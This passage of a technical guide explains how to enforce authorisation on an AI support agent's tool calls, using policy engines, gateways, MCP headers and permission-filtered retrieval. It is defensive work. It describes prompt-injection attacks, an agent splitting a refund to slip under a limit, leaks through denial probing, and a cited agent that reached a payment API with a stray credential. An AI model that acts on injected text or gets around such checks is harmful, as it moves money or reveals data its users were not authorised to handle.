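when { resource.fraud_review };
```

The principal is Ana, and the platform supplies her identity. The model supplies the order number and the amount. The order's region and fraud status have to come from the shop's database, since the model could get them wrong or copy them from a ticket.

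AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a request passes only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. A refund of 30 euros on order 4417 matches the permit and runs. A refund of 400 euros matches no rule, so Cedar denies it by default. If the order is under fraud review, a refund of 30 euros matches both the permit and the forbid, so Cedar denies it. The condition that the amount exceeds zero blocks negative amounts such as minus 500, which would otherwise pass because they are below 100.

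Because one matching permit is enough to allow a request, a new permit can override the limit in an existing one. If someone adds a permit for managers up to 500 euros and names Ana's team by mistake, Ana's limit no longer applies. A limit that must hold for everybody should be written as a forbid.

Open Policy Agent, the engine that Oracle A-Team used, has its own language, Rego. The same rule there would be:

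```
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "issue_refund"
  "eu_support" in input.employee.teams
  input.order.region == "EU"
  input.amount_eur > 0
  input.amount_eur <= 100
  not input.order.fraud_review
}
```

All the lines in the braces must be true for the rule to apply. Rego has no built-in default deny, so the author writes it in the third line. It also has no forbid rule that automatically overrides allow rules, so the author must put the fraud check in every rule that allows a refund, or in a final rule that combines them. Rego can produce any value, such as "hold" together with an approver's name, whereas Cedar produces only allow or deny. To get around this, Millstone and colleagues attach annotations to Cedar rules for the surrounding software to act on. One of their sample rules holds updates to top-priority issues for up to an hour while the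 on-call lead decides.

Cedar's narrower form also makes automated analysis possible. Given an accurate description of the data types, a tool can find rules that conflict, rules that have no effect and policies that deny everything. For rules as simple as Ana's, Cedar gives the author fewer ways to make a mistake. Open Policy Agent suits a company that already runs it or needs answers more detailed than allow or deny.

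Both versions above let the refund run if the order record lacks the fraud field. Cedar cannot evaluate the forbid and skips it, while Rego evaluates the "not" expression as true. A permit that requires a positive value, such as a fraud status of "clear", is safer because a missing field then leads to a denial.

### Why the agent's policy can only narrow the owner's

Suppose the support team, tired of refusals, adds a permit for 400 euros to the agent's policy. If the engine kept all rules in one pool, that permit would override finance's limit. Millstone and colleagues avoid this by evaluating the owner's rules and the agent's rules separately. Only an owner's rule can make a call eligible. The agent's rules can turn a permit into a hold or a denial, or reduce the data returned, but they can never loosen the result.

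They argue that most parts of a decision can be ordered from strict to loose. Deny is stricter than hold, a cap of 100 records is stricter than one of 500, and a list of fields is stricter than a longer list that contains it. To combine two restrictions, the engine takes their meet, which is the loosest result that satisfies both. If M is the result so far and r is a new restriction, the new result is M ∧ r. Because M ∧ r ≤ M, adding a restriction never loosens the result. For example, if the owner allows 500 tickets with six fields, and the agent's policy allows 100 tickets with four fields, three of which are also on the owner's list, the agent gets 100 tickets with three fields. The engine gets the same result whatever order it reads the rules in.

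The proof holds under five conditions:

- The platform attaches the agent's identity to every call, and every call passes through the boundary. An agent that could drop its identity would shed its own policy and rise to the owner's ceiling.
- The boundary denies any call without an owner's permit, and the rules, the credential and the outside data stay fixed while the two results are compared.
- Adding a filter to a query really narrows it. If the software cannot guarantee this for some query, it must refuse the query.
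- The boundary changes a write only in a direction known to be safe. Lowering a number restricts a refund, but it may loosen a setting that is itself a minimum.
- A decision that depends on outside data uses one fixed snapshot, and an approval covers only the exact call that the boundary held.

The third condition failed in the researchers' own experiment. In 116 trials, the mock backend mishandled queries to which the boundary had added a filter, and in 65 cases this broadened a filter. Leaving those trials out changed the estimated reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 percentage points, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also does not cover partial masking of text or a new permit from the owner, which widens the grant on purpose, and it applies to only one call at a time.

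### Privileges for one task

Progent can set privileges for a single request. It checks every tool call in ordinary code against rules on tool names and arguments, and a model can draft those rules from the user's request. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the Progent paper reports that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 percent to zero with hand-written rules and to 1.0 percent with drafted ones. The drafted rules lowered the share of completed tasks from 79.4 to 76.3 percent.

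Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system, reran the drafting version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a 26-billion-parameter open model and got weaker results. Attacks succeeded in 5.6 percent of cases, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 79.2 to 62.5 percent, though the completion figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two requests to pay a bill, one of them worded "like last month". Neither request named the account, so rules drafted from them could not restrict who received the money. Ana's agent would have the same problem if she asked it to refund "the customer who wrote this morning".

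*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a defence in which a model turns the user's request into a plan of permitted tools, arguments and steps before the agent reads any data. Code then checks the agent's calls against the plan. On logged runs of an older agent, the full plan cut attack success from 45.7 to 3.3 percent but flagged 40 percent of harmless tasks. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, and the rules on the order of steps caused the most false alarms. A version without the order rules, which also let the agent freely read the user's own data, allowed 4.3 percent of attacks and flagged about 28 percent of harmless tasks.

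These figures come from replays, which cannot show what an agent would do after a refusal. In a live pilot with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without the defence. The shop should begin with a list of tools for each kind of task, and restrict a tool's argument only when Ana's request specifies its value.

### Where a value came from

A policy can also restrict where an argument comes from. CaMeL uses a custom interpreter to keep the steps of a task separate from untrusted data, and each value carries capabilities that limit its use. A rule for the shop could let send_email take a recipient from the order record but not from the text of a ticket. A call would then fail if the model had copied an injected address into it. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero for some models. In the headline configuration, 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks were completed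 with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. The loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations.

Agenra applies rules of this kind to single arguments. In its main example, an agent may email a report only if the body comes from the operation that removes private fields, and the same text from any other source does not qualify. But that rule checks only the last step, so an attacker's text still passes if the agent first runs it through the approved operation. Agenra needs a second rule on the operation's input to stop this.

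Legitimate values can come from untrusted documents too. In the banking tasks, Yu and colleagues' system allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This stopped the attacks on the bill, but the system also refused to pay the real bill, whose account number appeared only in the file. The shop can avoid this problem for refunds because issue_refund takes an order number and has no argument for the recipient. The payment service can return the money to where it came from.

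### Three refunds of 40 euros

Suppose a customer wants 120 euros back on order 4417. The policy denies a refund of 120 euros, so the agent proposes three refunds of 40 euros. Each is below Ana's limit of 100 euros and the 50-euro threshold for confirmation. Cedar allows all three because it evaluates each request separately, and the customer receives 120 euros without anyone approving it.

To prevent this, finance first has to decide that the limit applies to the total for an order. The engine then needs a record of earlier calls. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in 2026, can express such a rule. This one adapts an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*:

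```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum eur for (eur: Long), (p: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h
        (AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
          input.amount_eur: eur } && tp(p))))
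    == paid && paid > 100
};
```

The rule adds up all refund requests for the same order in the past 24 hours, including the current one. The total is 40 after the first refund and 80 after the second. The third would make it 120, so the forbid applies. If finance also interprets the 50-euro threshold as a total, the second refund needs confirmation.

It matters that the rule counts requests rather than completed responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 each that arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed responses allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The drawback of counting requests is that a failed refund still uses up part of the limit. For payments, that is the better error, because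 a refund that seems to have failed may have gone through.

The total covers only one session, and whoever sends the requests chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset the limit by starting a new session. In the shop, the harness should set the identifier so that the model cannot change it. But if each conversation is a new session, Ana can still refund another 100 euros by opening a second conversation. Adding or changing a history rule also resets the total, because it ends the active sessions and new ones start with an empty history. The payment service should therefore enforce any limit that has to hold for the whole day, because it has the complete record of refunds.

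Rules that depend on past events also lose some of Cedar's advantages. The engine has to store those events, and AWS's tools for formally analysing Cedar policies do not work on these conditions. Millstone and colleagues designed totals of this kind but left them out of their released prototype, so their experiment does not test them.

Agenra accounts for earlier calls through quotas that calls use up. The user's permissions and the application's ceiling have separate quotas, and a call needs room in both. These quotas limit the number of effects, not the amount of money. A quota of two refunds per order would block the third 40-euro refund, but it would also block a third refund of 5 euros and allow two of 100 euros each.

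Quotas make changes to a policy harder to predict, because widening a permission can block legitimate actions that were previously allowed. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example with deletions, adapted here to refunds. The first permission allows one refund on order B, and the second allows one on order A, so the agent can refund A and then B. Now someone widens the first permission to cover either order. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so refunding A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can also now refund A twice, a duplicate payment that the original policy prevented.

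The researchers wrote a checker that certifies changes that preserve every sequence of calls that used to work. Of 51 changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending a report preserved every old sequence but also permitted a second email.

### Who writes the policy

Most companies already have their rules in ordinary language, in a handbook or in the agent's prompt. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that automatically converts such rules to Cedar. Yu and colleagues measured the errors that such conversions can introduce. In NOMOS, a model extracts candidate rules from a written policy, and ordinary code checks each one against the list of tools and their arguments.

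Many of the candidate rules could not have worked. The checks repaired or rejected 36.7 percent of the candidates for an airline's policy and 13.2 percent for a retailer's. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication. Another rule required confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A more capable model made some of the same errors, and six of its 91 candidates referred to arguments that the tool does not have.

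A rule can also be well formed and still block the wrong calls. Yu and colleagues checked for this by replaying rules over recorded conversations. One rule refused 95.9 percent of the calls it governed in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly. For similar checks on live traffic, AWS offers a mode in which the engine logs its decisions without enforcing them.

With the surviving rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the retailer. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. These were simulated customer-service conversations, and the researchers judged violations against their own encoding of the policy.

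Neither the checks nor the proofs show whether a rule matches its owner's intent. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an attack through a calendar entry succeeded because the compiled rule was weaker than the clause it came from, and the gate applied the rule exactly as written. If finance types 1000 instead of 100 in Ana's rule, Cedar will accept it. The support team's cap still stops the agent at 150 euros, but the engine will treat a refund of 140 euros as within Ana's rights and report no error. The head of finance is more likely to notice the mistake in a list of sample decisions than in the code. With the correct limit, the list would show that a refund of 30 euros on an EU order runs, 80 waits for approval, 101 fails, and 30 on a US order fails.

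## Placing the check so that no call goes around it

A correct refund rule protects the shop only if software checks every refund against it. A decision point evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point applies the result by stopping the call, changing it or letting it through. The decision point can run on any machine that the enforcement point can reach. The location of the enforcement point matters more, because it determines which calls can avoid the check.

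### Four places for the check

A refund passes through up to four pieces of software that could contain an enforcement point. The harness receives the proposed call from the model. A gateway, a proxy between agents and their tools, may forward it. The tool server, which implements issue_refund, turns the call into a request to the payment service, the backend that moves the money.

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | How a call gets around it | Cost |
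|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The conversation, Ana's session, the tool list and the proposed call | Any call this harness runs | A shell command, or another agent without the hook | Every harness needs its own copy |
| Gateway | Calls and responses of all connected agents, usually without the conversation | Any call that passes through it | A direct connection to the tool server or the backend | An extra network step, a mapping for every tool, and outages that affect all agents |
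| Tool server | The arguments and what the tool will do with them | Any call to its own tools, from any client | A direct request to the backend with a valid credential | Developers must add the check to every server, and the shop cannot change servers that others run |
| Backend | Complete, current records and the caller's credential | Every request, including those from scripts | A credential with broader rights | The service must support narrow permissions for each user |

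A check in the backend is the hardest to bypass, because no other system can pay the refund. But the backend may lack the facts needed to apply a rule about the agent's task. For example, the shop's agent is allowed to email only the customer on the open ticket, but the mail server has no record of which ticket is open. Evaluating the rules takes little time wherever it happens. Microsoft, which publishes a toolkit that checks calls between agents and tool servers, measured less than a millisecond per call for typical rules.

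*Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026), an article from the authorisation vendor Cerbos, compares a gateway with a hook inside LiteLLM, a proxy that applications use to call models. The gateway checks each call with an outside policy engine and can only accept or refuse it. The hook can also rewrite a request, for example by removing a forbidden tool. Baran attributes this difference to placement, but the limitation is specific to that gateway, because the boundary that Millstone and colleagues built is also a proxy in the path and does rewrite requests.

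Baran also cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that every system a call passes through should check it, including the one that finally acts on it. In the shop, the payment service would enforce the limits that must never fail, such as Ana's 100-euro refund limit. The gateway would enforce rules that depend on the agent, and a hook could withhold issue_refund from tasks that only need to read data. Several checks can become inconsistent, though. If finance raises Ana's limit at the gateway but not in the payment service, her larger refunds will keep failing, so both should read the limit from the same source.

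### One refund through a gateway

Ana asks for the 30-euro refund on order 4417, and the model proposes the call. The harness sends the call to the gateway with an access token it obtained when Ana signed in. The token names Ana as the user and the support agent as the client. The model never receives the token, so it cannot change whose rights apply.

The gateway first validates the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, as Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, a draft standard for such checks, require. It then translates the call into a question for the decision point:

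```
{ "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "ana@shop.example" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "4417",
                "properties": { "region": "EU",
                                "fraud_status": "clear" } },
  "context":  { "agent": "support-agent", "amount_eur": 30 } }
```

The names of Ana and the agent come from the token, and the order number and amount come from the model's arguments. The gateway looks up the region and fraud status in the shop's order database.

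This format is the AuthZEN Authorization API, which *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity. The foundation's members approved it in January 2026, and the text is not subject to further revision (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). A shop can therefore replace its policy engine with another that supports the API without redesigning the gateway.

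The authorisation check returns a single true or false, with optional details. A denial arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and "false" in the body, so a gateway that read only the status code would let every denied refund through.

Some calls need several authorisation decisions. An email to two customers needs one for each recipient, and the API accepts requests for both decisions together. By default it evaluates them all, but it also has a mode that stops at the first permit. In that mode, if the first recipient is permitted, the second is not checked. Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft requires every decision to be positive before the tool runs.

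The decision point permits Ana's refund, and the gateway can now narrow the request. For search_tickets, it would restrict the region to the EU, but a refund offers less to narrow. Reducing a refund from 120 euros to 100 would respect Ana's limit but underpay the customer by an amount nobody chose, so the gateway should refuse such a call. It should also build the outgoing request from the values it checked instead of forwarding the original text. If that text contained the amount twice, the gateway might read one figure and the payment service the other.

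The gateway then exchanges Ana's token for a second one that works only at the payment service, and sends the request. The agent never holds the second token, so no injected instruction can make the agent reveal it or use it elsewhere.

Finally, the gateway writes an audit record with Ana's name, the agent, the tool, the arguments as received and as sent, the facts it looked up, the policy version, the decision and the payment service's reference. The gateway can also attach an identifier to its authorisation request, and AuthZEN requires the decision point to return it. An investigator can use this identifier to match the gateway's log entries with the decision point's.

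### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to the builder

The Model Context Protocol carries tool calls but does not perform these steps. In April 2026, Microsoft observed that the protocol had no built-in point where software checks policy before a tool runs. The July revision makes such a check easier to build. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post, every HTTP request must now include its method and tool name in headers, so a gateway can authorise a call without parsing the body.

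By default, those headers do not include the amount. A gateway that reads only the tool name can decide whether Ana may use issue_refund, but not whether 400 euros is too much. The protocol lets a tool's author copy chosen arguments into headers, and it defines an error for headers that do not match the body (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2026). The gateway should still compare the two, because the tool acts on the arguments in the body.

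Each request also contains the name and version of the client software. The client fills these in itself, so the gateway has to take the agent's identity from the token. The revision also removed sessions from the protocol. A server that must keep data between calls now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A model can pass any handle it has received, so the server must check that the handle belongs to Ana.

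The revision's other authorisation changes concern how clients and servers establish which authority issued a token, and none of them determines whether a particular refund may run. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and concludes that they clarify existing practice without adding new concepts.

Tulshibagwale and Olivier's COAZ draft addresses part of this gap. Under it, a tool's published description includes a mapping that specifies which arguments identify the resource and which token fields identify the user. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) announced new drafts in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* on 31 July, with two approval stages still ahead. If no component in the path reads the mapping, only the broad OAuth scopes remain to protect the call. The mapping also comes from the tool server, whose operator could carelessly or maliciously describe a refund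 as an action on some harmless resource. The shop should therefore write its own mapping for any server it does not run.

A client can also get data through the protocol without a tool call. Servers can offer documents as "resources", which the client reads with a different method. If the ticket server did this, a gateway that checked only tool calls would let the agent read US tickets. Millstone and colleagues list resources, prompts and streamed responses among the paths that need separate checks and that their prototype did not cover. The safe default is for the gateway to refuse any method it has no mapping for.

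### Tools that do not describe their output

A gateway needs a description of the structure of the data it checks. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that all 1,856 tools it surveyed declared an input schema, a machine-readable description of their arguments. Only 234 (12.6 percent) declared an output schema.

A missing response schema hardly matters for issue_refund, because the check concerns the arguments. For read_order, the gateway must decide which response fields the model may receive. Without a schema, the shop has to work out the fields from sample responses, which may omit a rare field such as an internal fraud note. Rules about fields may then belong in the tool server or the backend, whose developers know the record format.

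Many MCP tools also lack descriptions of their risk. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 randomly drawn servers and found that 58.8 percent had no safety annotations, the hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. A gateway would interrupt a lot of harmless work if it treated every unmarked tool as destructive, and would be unsafe if it treated them all as harmless. The shop avoids both problems by using its own table of tools.

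Schemas also change, and Baran warns that a rule stops matching when a developer renames the field it reads. If "amount_eur" became "amount", Ana's permit would no longer apply and her refunds would fail, which somebody would soon report. A forbid rule on the old name would fail silently, because Cedar skips a rule it cannot evaluate, and another permit could then allow the calls it used to block. The gateway should store the schema that the rules were written for and refuse calls to a tool whose schema has changed until someone has reviewed the rules.

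### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a gateway of this kind, AgentCore Gateway, and its policy feature, Policy, has been generally available since March 2026. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes the gateway as the enforcement point and Policy as the rules engine. The gateway accepts tokens from the company's identity provider and only from approved clients. The rules are written in Cedar and can refer to the user's role in the token, the tool's arguments and the time of day.

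The gateway uses separate credentials for its outgoing requests. For services described in OpenAPI, a common format for documenting web interfaces, AWS lists an API key or an OAuth client-credentials grant. Both identify the gateway, not Ana, so a payment service connected this way could not apply her limit itself. The same guidance lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, so a buyer should check whether each service will receive that identity before connecting it.

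The sample policies also need review before use. One in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds when the amount is below $500. It sets no lower bound, so a negative amount would go through unless the refund tool rejects it.

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service evaluates every action an agent takes through the gateway. The customer is responsible for preventing the agent from acting outside the gateway.

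### Hidden tools and open routes

A server can hide a tool without blocking calls to it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) allows a server to limit its tool list to those the caller's scopes permit. This is useful because a model that never receives a refund tool will not plan around it or waste turns on calls that fail. A list tailored to Ana needs a "private" cache setting, or a shared cache could serve it to another employee's agent.

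The tool list only shows the model which tools are available, so removing a tool from the list does not prevent the model from calling it. A call is a request that contains a tool name, and the model can get the name issue_refund from earlier in the conversation or from a customer's ticket. The harness may then forward the call, and the server may run it. Millstone and colleagues therefore require a check on the execution path of every tool that remains callable.

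A shell tool creates a larger gap. A gateway for tool calls would receive only the text of a command, which isn't enough to reliably predict what the command will do. If there is a stray credential on the same machine, the command could use it to call the payment service directly, much as the PocketOS agent did with Railway's API.

Local tool servers can leave such credentials exposed. Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, where a shell running under the same account can often read them.

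The shop can close these routes with four measures:

- Give the agent no shell, since support work does not need one.
- Run the agent in a sandbox whose network rules allow connections only to the gateway and the model provider.
- Keep service credentials in the gateway and out of the sandbox's files and environment.
- Have the payment service reject agent traffic that does not come from the gateway.

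A developer can test the network rules by sending a request to the payment service from inside the sandbox with a valid test key. The request should fail. Coding agents usually need a shell, so most of the protection has to come from the network rules and the backend's own permissions.

A call can also pass through the gateway without full inspection. Baran notes that the gateway in the comparison reads only a limited portion of each request body before requesting a decision. The gateway should refuse a body that exceeds the limit, because the unread part could contain an argument that would change the decision.

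### When the decision point fails or the policy changes

If the decision point is unreachable, the gateway should refuse the call. Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft requires this and gives outages, denials and mapping errors separate error codes. The harness should also keep these errors separate. A denied call will fail again, so the agent should stop and tell Ana. After an outage of the decision point, the agent can safely retry later because the payment service never received the request. If the harness reported the outage as "not allowed" too, Ana might ask a manager to approve a refund she is entitled to make.

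In its guidance, as Baran reports it, the Coalition for Secure AI also asks for a defined fallback, such as handing the task to a person. At the support desk, Ana could make urgent refunds herself on the payment service's own screen, which applies her limit without the gateway. The shop could also run the decision point on the same machine as the gateway, using a local copy of the policy. This would prevent most outages, but the copy might be out of date.

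Policies can change during a task. Suppose finance lowers Ana's limit to 20 euros after the agent has read order 4417 but before it proposes the 30-euro refund. A gateway that checks each call against the current policy will deny the refund, while one that reuses earlier decisions may let it through. Similarly, if the policy reads Ana's team from her token, removing her from the team has no effect until the token expires. The gateway can look up her team in the staff directory for each call, or the shop can issue tokens that last only a few minutes.

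A policy change can also leave a task half done, with the refund paid and the email to the customer now forbidden. The agent should then tell Ana which steps took effect, so that she can write to the customer herself. The policy may also change while a call waits for approval. In a draft profile listed on the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page, the decision point evaluates the request again after approval.

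### What a denial reveals

A detailed refusal helps an honest user. If Ana's agent receives an error stating that a refund exceeds her limit, it can tell her to ask a manager. If it receives only a generic failure message, it may try again with a different amount. But the model may also repeat the detailed explanation to somebody else.

Millstone and colleagues return an opaque failure for every denial and keep policy names and internal reasons from the agent. The AuthZEN specification offers a compromise, with an example in which the decision point gives administrators one reason and users another. The shop can reveal facts that Ana already knows, such as her own limit, and conceal anything about records she is not allowed to see. The agent should receive the same reply for a US order as for an order number that does not exist, because replying "access denied" to one and "not found" to the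 other would confirm which orders are real.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit such differences. Text planted in a document leads the agent to attempt a forbidden call. The enforcement point blocks it, but the refusal indicates that a protected record exists, and the agent includes this fact in a later message that is allowed. Systems that track where data came from don't detect the leak, because the blocked call returned no data to track. One refusal reveals little, but a series of attempts can reveal which records exist or what the limits are.

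Chinaei's proposed defence records each denial and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. The defence therefore also flags harmless calls, such as an email that Ana requests just after mistyping an order number. It blocked the attacks in all three test scenarios, while a simpler tracker missed them all. Three scenarios are too few to show how often agents leak information this way or how many legitimate calls the defence would block.

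The shop can take simpler steps first. It can give the same reply for missing and forbidden orders, which removes the most obvious signal. An alarm on repeated denials, which AWS also recommends, can reveal a series of probes. Letting the agent email only the customer on the open ticket keeps the information from outsiders, but it does not help if that customer planted the text.

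## Filtering what the agent may read

When Ana's agent searches for late deliveries, a permission filter has to remove the US tickets before the model receives the results. Depending on when the software applies the filter, the search can leak no US tickets, leak them occasionally, or hide tickets that Ana needs.

### Relevance and permission

Many agents search by meaning. An embedding model converts each chunk of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors. The search converts Ana's question the same way and returns the chunks with the closest vectors. If a customer in Texas wrote the clearest complaint about a late delivery, that ticket comes first, whether or not Ana may read it. Keyword search also ignores permissions, because its score depends only on the words.

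Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for safe retrieval as two tests that every returned document must pass:

```
{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ  and  P(u, d) = permit }
```

D is the collection, q is the query and u is the user. The search returns a document d only if its relevance exceeds the threshold θ and the policy P permits the user to see it. Better ranking cannot replace the permission check, because a better search engine would find the Texan ticket more reliably.

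Arceo and Narsing tested the condition with three fictional tenants, which are groups that share one system but must not see each other's data. The tenants were finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. In each configuration, the researchers ran 300 queries for another tenant's documents. Without a filter, 98 to 100 percent of these queries returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with a filter none did. The unfiltered rate was high partly because the queries targeted forbidden material and the best match was nearly always forbidden. In a separate benchmark with artificial vectors, unfiltered search leaked on 52 percent of queries.

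Another 90 queries contained injected instructions, such as a claim to have a different role. Unfiltered search leaked on 80 percent of them in one configuration and 62 percent in another, while filtered search leaked on none. The filter compares the user's attributes with the document's, so the wording of the query cannot change the result.

The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search. Contacting the authentication server took 14 milliseconds, looking up the tenant's store took about 5, and evaluating the policy took less than one. A call to the hosted model took three to seven seconds, so leaving the filter out would save little time.

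The zero result depends on three assumptions that real systems break: the login system identifies the right tenant, every document has a correct ownership label that never changes, and the store applies filters correctly.

### Inside the query, after the search or in the model

| Approach | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the query | The best permitted results | Every route to the data needs the condition |
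| Filter after the search | The permitted results among those the search fetched | Permitted results go missing in a large collection |
| Ask the model to withhold | Everything, including forbidden text | The model may reveal the text or act on it |

Telling the model in its prompt to withhold data is the weakest option, because the model already has the data when it applies the rule. A related approach relies on the agent not to read records it lacks permission to see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested this on 12 tasks in which the agent had to establish its permission before reading a record. GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, read the record before establishing permission in 13.9 percent of runs. Adding a general checklist to the prompt eliminated these early reads, but 12 tasks are too few to show that it always would.

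Agents that write their own database queries vary more in how often they break access rules. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) reports a small study in which models had to write queries that respected limits on which rows a role could see. DeepSeek-Coder violated the rules in 50.3 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8 percent. At the lower rate, a support desk running a thousand such queries a day would still have about 28 violations daily.

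A separate model can also do the filtering. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used small open models to judge whether a user's role permitted a question and its answer. The 389 test questions concerned spells in the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard, for example, may read only about wizards' spells. The best model was right 85 percent of the time. A simpler system, which used the same model to write the answers but filtered by comparing the user's role with the document's label, was right 91 percent of the time. Its errors came from searches that missed the right document and from answers the model gave from its training, not from the comparison.

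Filtering after the search keeps forbidden text from the model, but it can lose permitted results. Suppose Ana may read only EU tickets and needs the five about one courier. The search fetches the 25 closest tickets, and the filter then removes the US ones. If 20 US tickets match equally well, the search fetches all 25 and Ana gets her five. If US sales grow and 245 US tickets match equally well, the search fetches only 25 of the 250 matches, and Ana gets 0.5 EU tickets on average. With 12,495 matching US tickets, she gets nothing from nearly every search.

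Arceo and Narsing measured the same decline in a store that could filter only after searching. They fetched five times as many results as they needed and calculated Recall@5, the share of the five best permitted results that the user receives.

| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the growth of the store, which suggests that other tenants' documents matched about as well as the user's own. Recall should fall more slowly where tenants write about different subjects. Nothing leaked at any size, so a test that checked only for leaks would pass while the agent told Ana that no EU deliveries were late. Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a filtered view as complete, and that a notice about missing results can reveal that protected records exist.

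Late filtering also leaks if any step passes the text on before the filter runs, for example by logging, caching or reranking the results. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which systems that filtered after searching exposed forbidden text in 86.1 percent of queries. Arceo and Narsing's zero applies to what the search returned after filtering, so it doesn't rule out these earlier leaks.

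A filter inside the query avoids both problems, because the search considers only permitted records. Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that support this, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus. Their own system filters the results again afterwards, which took less than 3 milliseconds even with 50,000 chunks. The shop should still measure recall on its own data, because some fast indexes examine only a limited number of neighbours.

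The permission condition must apply to the whole query. Suppose the agent writes a query for tickets that are about late deliveries or have high priority, and software appends the region:

```
WHERE topic = 'late delivery' OR priority = 'high' AND region = 'EU'
```

SQL, the standard database language, evaluates AND before OR, so this returns late-delivery tickets from every region. The correct version puts the agent's conditions in brackets:

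```
WHERE (topic = 'late delivery' OR priority = 'high') AND region = 'EU'
```

Editing the query as text makes this mistake more likely. The system in *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) instead parses the model's SQL into a tree and adds the required condition to every part that reads a protected table. It refuses any query that mentions a table the user isn't authorised to read.

### Row-level security

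With row-level security, the condition belongs to the table instead of the query. The database adds it whenever a restricted account reads the table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the shop could write:

```
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_regions ON tickets FOR SELECT
USING (region IN (
  SELECT region FROM staff_regions
  WHERE employee = current_setting('app.employee')
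));
```

The gateway sets app.employee to Ana's name at the start of each transaction, and the table staff_regions lists only the EU for her, so even a query for all tickets returns only EU tickets. Cockroach Labs' *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), an article from a database vendor, points out that this protection holds even when a developer forgets a condition or a program builds the query at run time.

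The gateway should set the name for one transaction only, or a reused connection could run the next employee's query with Ana's rights. An agent that writes its own SQL needs a stricter design, because any database user can change a setting like app.employee. The shop could give each employee a separate database account and base the policy on the account name.

The experiment that Liu and colleagues cite for row-level security is weaker evidence than their survey suggests. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs on 50,000 documents from 20 tenants. The first searched for similar vectors and then checked permissions in application code, while the second did both in a single PostgreSQL query. Over 1,000 simulated queries, the first leaked on 0.2 percent and the second on none.

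That is a difference of two queries, and the first design's rate depends on which application bugs the researchers chose to simulate. Their printed query also contains the tenant's identifier as an ordinary WHERE condition, which a developer could forget. The result therefore supports filtering inside the query, but the researchers did not test a policy attached to the table. The argument for row-level security is based on its design, since the rule still applies when a query omits the condition. Budigi and Sirigiri's single query was also faster, taking 0.46 milliseconds with tenant and category filters, compared with 1.77 milliseconds for the split design.

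Row-level security can be one of several layers. Mondal's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* describes an analytics agent in production at the company PAR. The agent combines signed requests, a check on the meaning of each question, and data isolation in ordinary code. The isolation is meant to hold even if someone manipulates the model.

### From records to fields

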